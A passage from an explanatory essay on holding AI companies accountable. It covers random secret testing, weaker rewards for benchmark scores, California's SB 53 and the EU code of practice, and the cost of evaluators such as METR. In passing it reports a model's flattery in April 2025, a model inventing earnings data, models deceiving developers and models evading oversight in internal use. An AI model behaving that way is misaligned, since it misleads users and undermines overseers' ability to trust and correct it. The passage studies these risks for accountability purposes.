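Secrecy also wears off as the company learns from past tests. Truong and colleagues show that if the company starts with expectations that match society's priorities, the limit on the loss after repeated tests is

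4B × m / (m + N)

where m is the number of tasks the evaluator has revealed so far and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten revealed each week, this guarantee becomes worthless after 34 weeks. The evaluator could reveal one task a week instead, but the weekly score would then be much noisier. If scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over ten tasks would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, while the score on a single task would have the full 30.

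Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep discovering new tasks through outside feedback and adding them to the collection. Drawing fresh questions from the same range of tasks is not enough, because the company can still learn that range. They illustrate the trade-off with a partly simulated experiment based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so there is no evidence yet of how real companies would respond.

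Random tests could have helped with flattery in April 2025, because OpenAI would have had more reason to check for it if the company had expected that an outsider might. They can't help in the same way with accountability, which has no score to select at random. Random testing also requires evaluators to keep secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

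### Smaller rewards for scores

A company could also keep its tests but attach smaller rewards to the results. In the multitask example at the start, this helps when scored and unscored work compete. Cutting the reward from 4.5 to 1.5 then changes the safety team's effort from 10 units of scored work and 1 of unscored work to 6 and 3. If the value of the work is the product of the two efforts, it rises from 10 to 18, which is also more than the 16 the team achieves with no reward.

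A small reward is a mistake if the two kinds of work help each other, because the team does 14 units of scored work and 13 of unscored work, compared with 18 and 15 under the large reward. If the two kinds are independent, the small reward reduces scored work without protecting unscored work. A company would therefore need to know how its tasks interact before weakening its incentives, and no AI company has published an estimate of that interaction.

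A company might treat a bad score as a reason to investigate instead of an automatic failure, and ignore small score improvements when deciding promotions. Managers might still favour people who raised the scores. The company also has little control over the rewards that come from customers, who may compare models by their benchmark results whatever its internal rules.

### What the law requires

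Laws can impose consequences for neglecting duties that have no score. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take the most computing power to train. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

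| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model that includes a summary of its catastrophic risks | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where necessary |
| Incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Tell the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
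| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain colleagues, and an anonymous internal channel | No retaliation against workers who report serious risks to the authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

These rules do more for accountability to officials than for transparency to the public. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions is similar, but it depends on an agreement with the company.

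California defines critical safety incidents narrowly, mostly as deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The incident in which a model invented earnings data would probably not qualify, so OpenAI's voluntary framework covers behaviour that the state's definition leaves out. In its framework for complying with both sets of rules, OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has released, and only in some cases to internal use, where a model might evade oversight.

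California's whistleblower law has a similar gap. It protects safety staff who take concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who speaks to one may have to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

SB 53 may also give companies a reason to promise less. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own published framework, and a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. Still, legal deadlines seem to have done more than voluntary grades to make companies publish fuller frameworks.

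### The price of judgement

The main objection to relying on people's judgement is that it is slow, costly and open to favouritism. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's working time, spread over eleven weeks, to answer one set of questions about one company. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report in May. Developers can run a benchmark on every new version of a model and compare the results at once, but they could not commission an eleven-week investigation each time.

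Judgement also allows evaluators to be lenient with companies they depend on. Donors fund METR, which has a conflict-of-interest policy and took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, but the companies it examines give it access and free use of models. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can meet the financial part of this standard and still worry that it will lose access if its report is harsh. METR's published criticisms suggest that it has resisted this pressure at least some of the time.

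Scores leave room for favouritism because companies choose which benchmarks to publish, but anyone with access to the same model and test can check a score. Judgements are easier to check when evaluators publish their reasons and more than one group examines the same question. The judgements of OpenAI's four assessors could be compared in this way, but each assessor works within its own agreed scope, so perhaps no two will ever judge the same decision.
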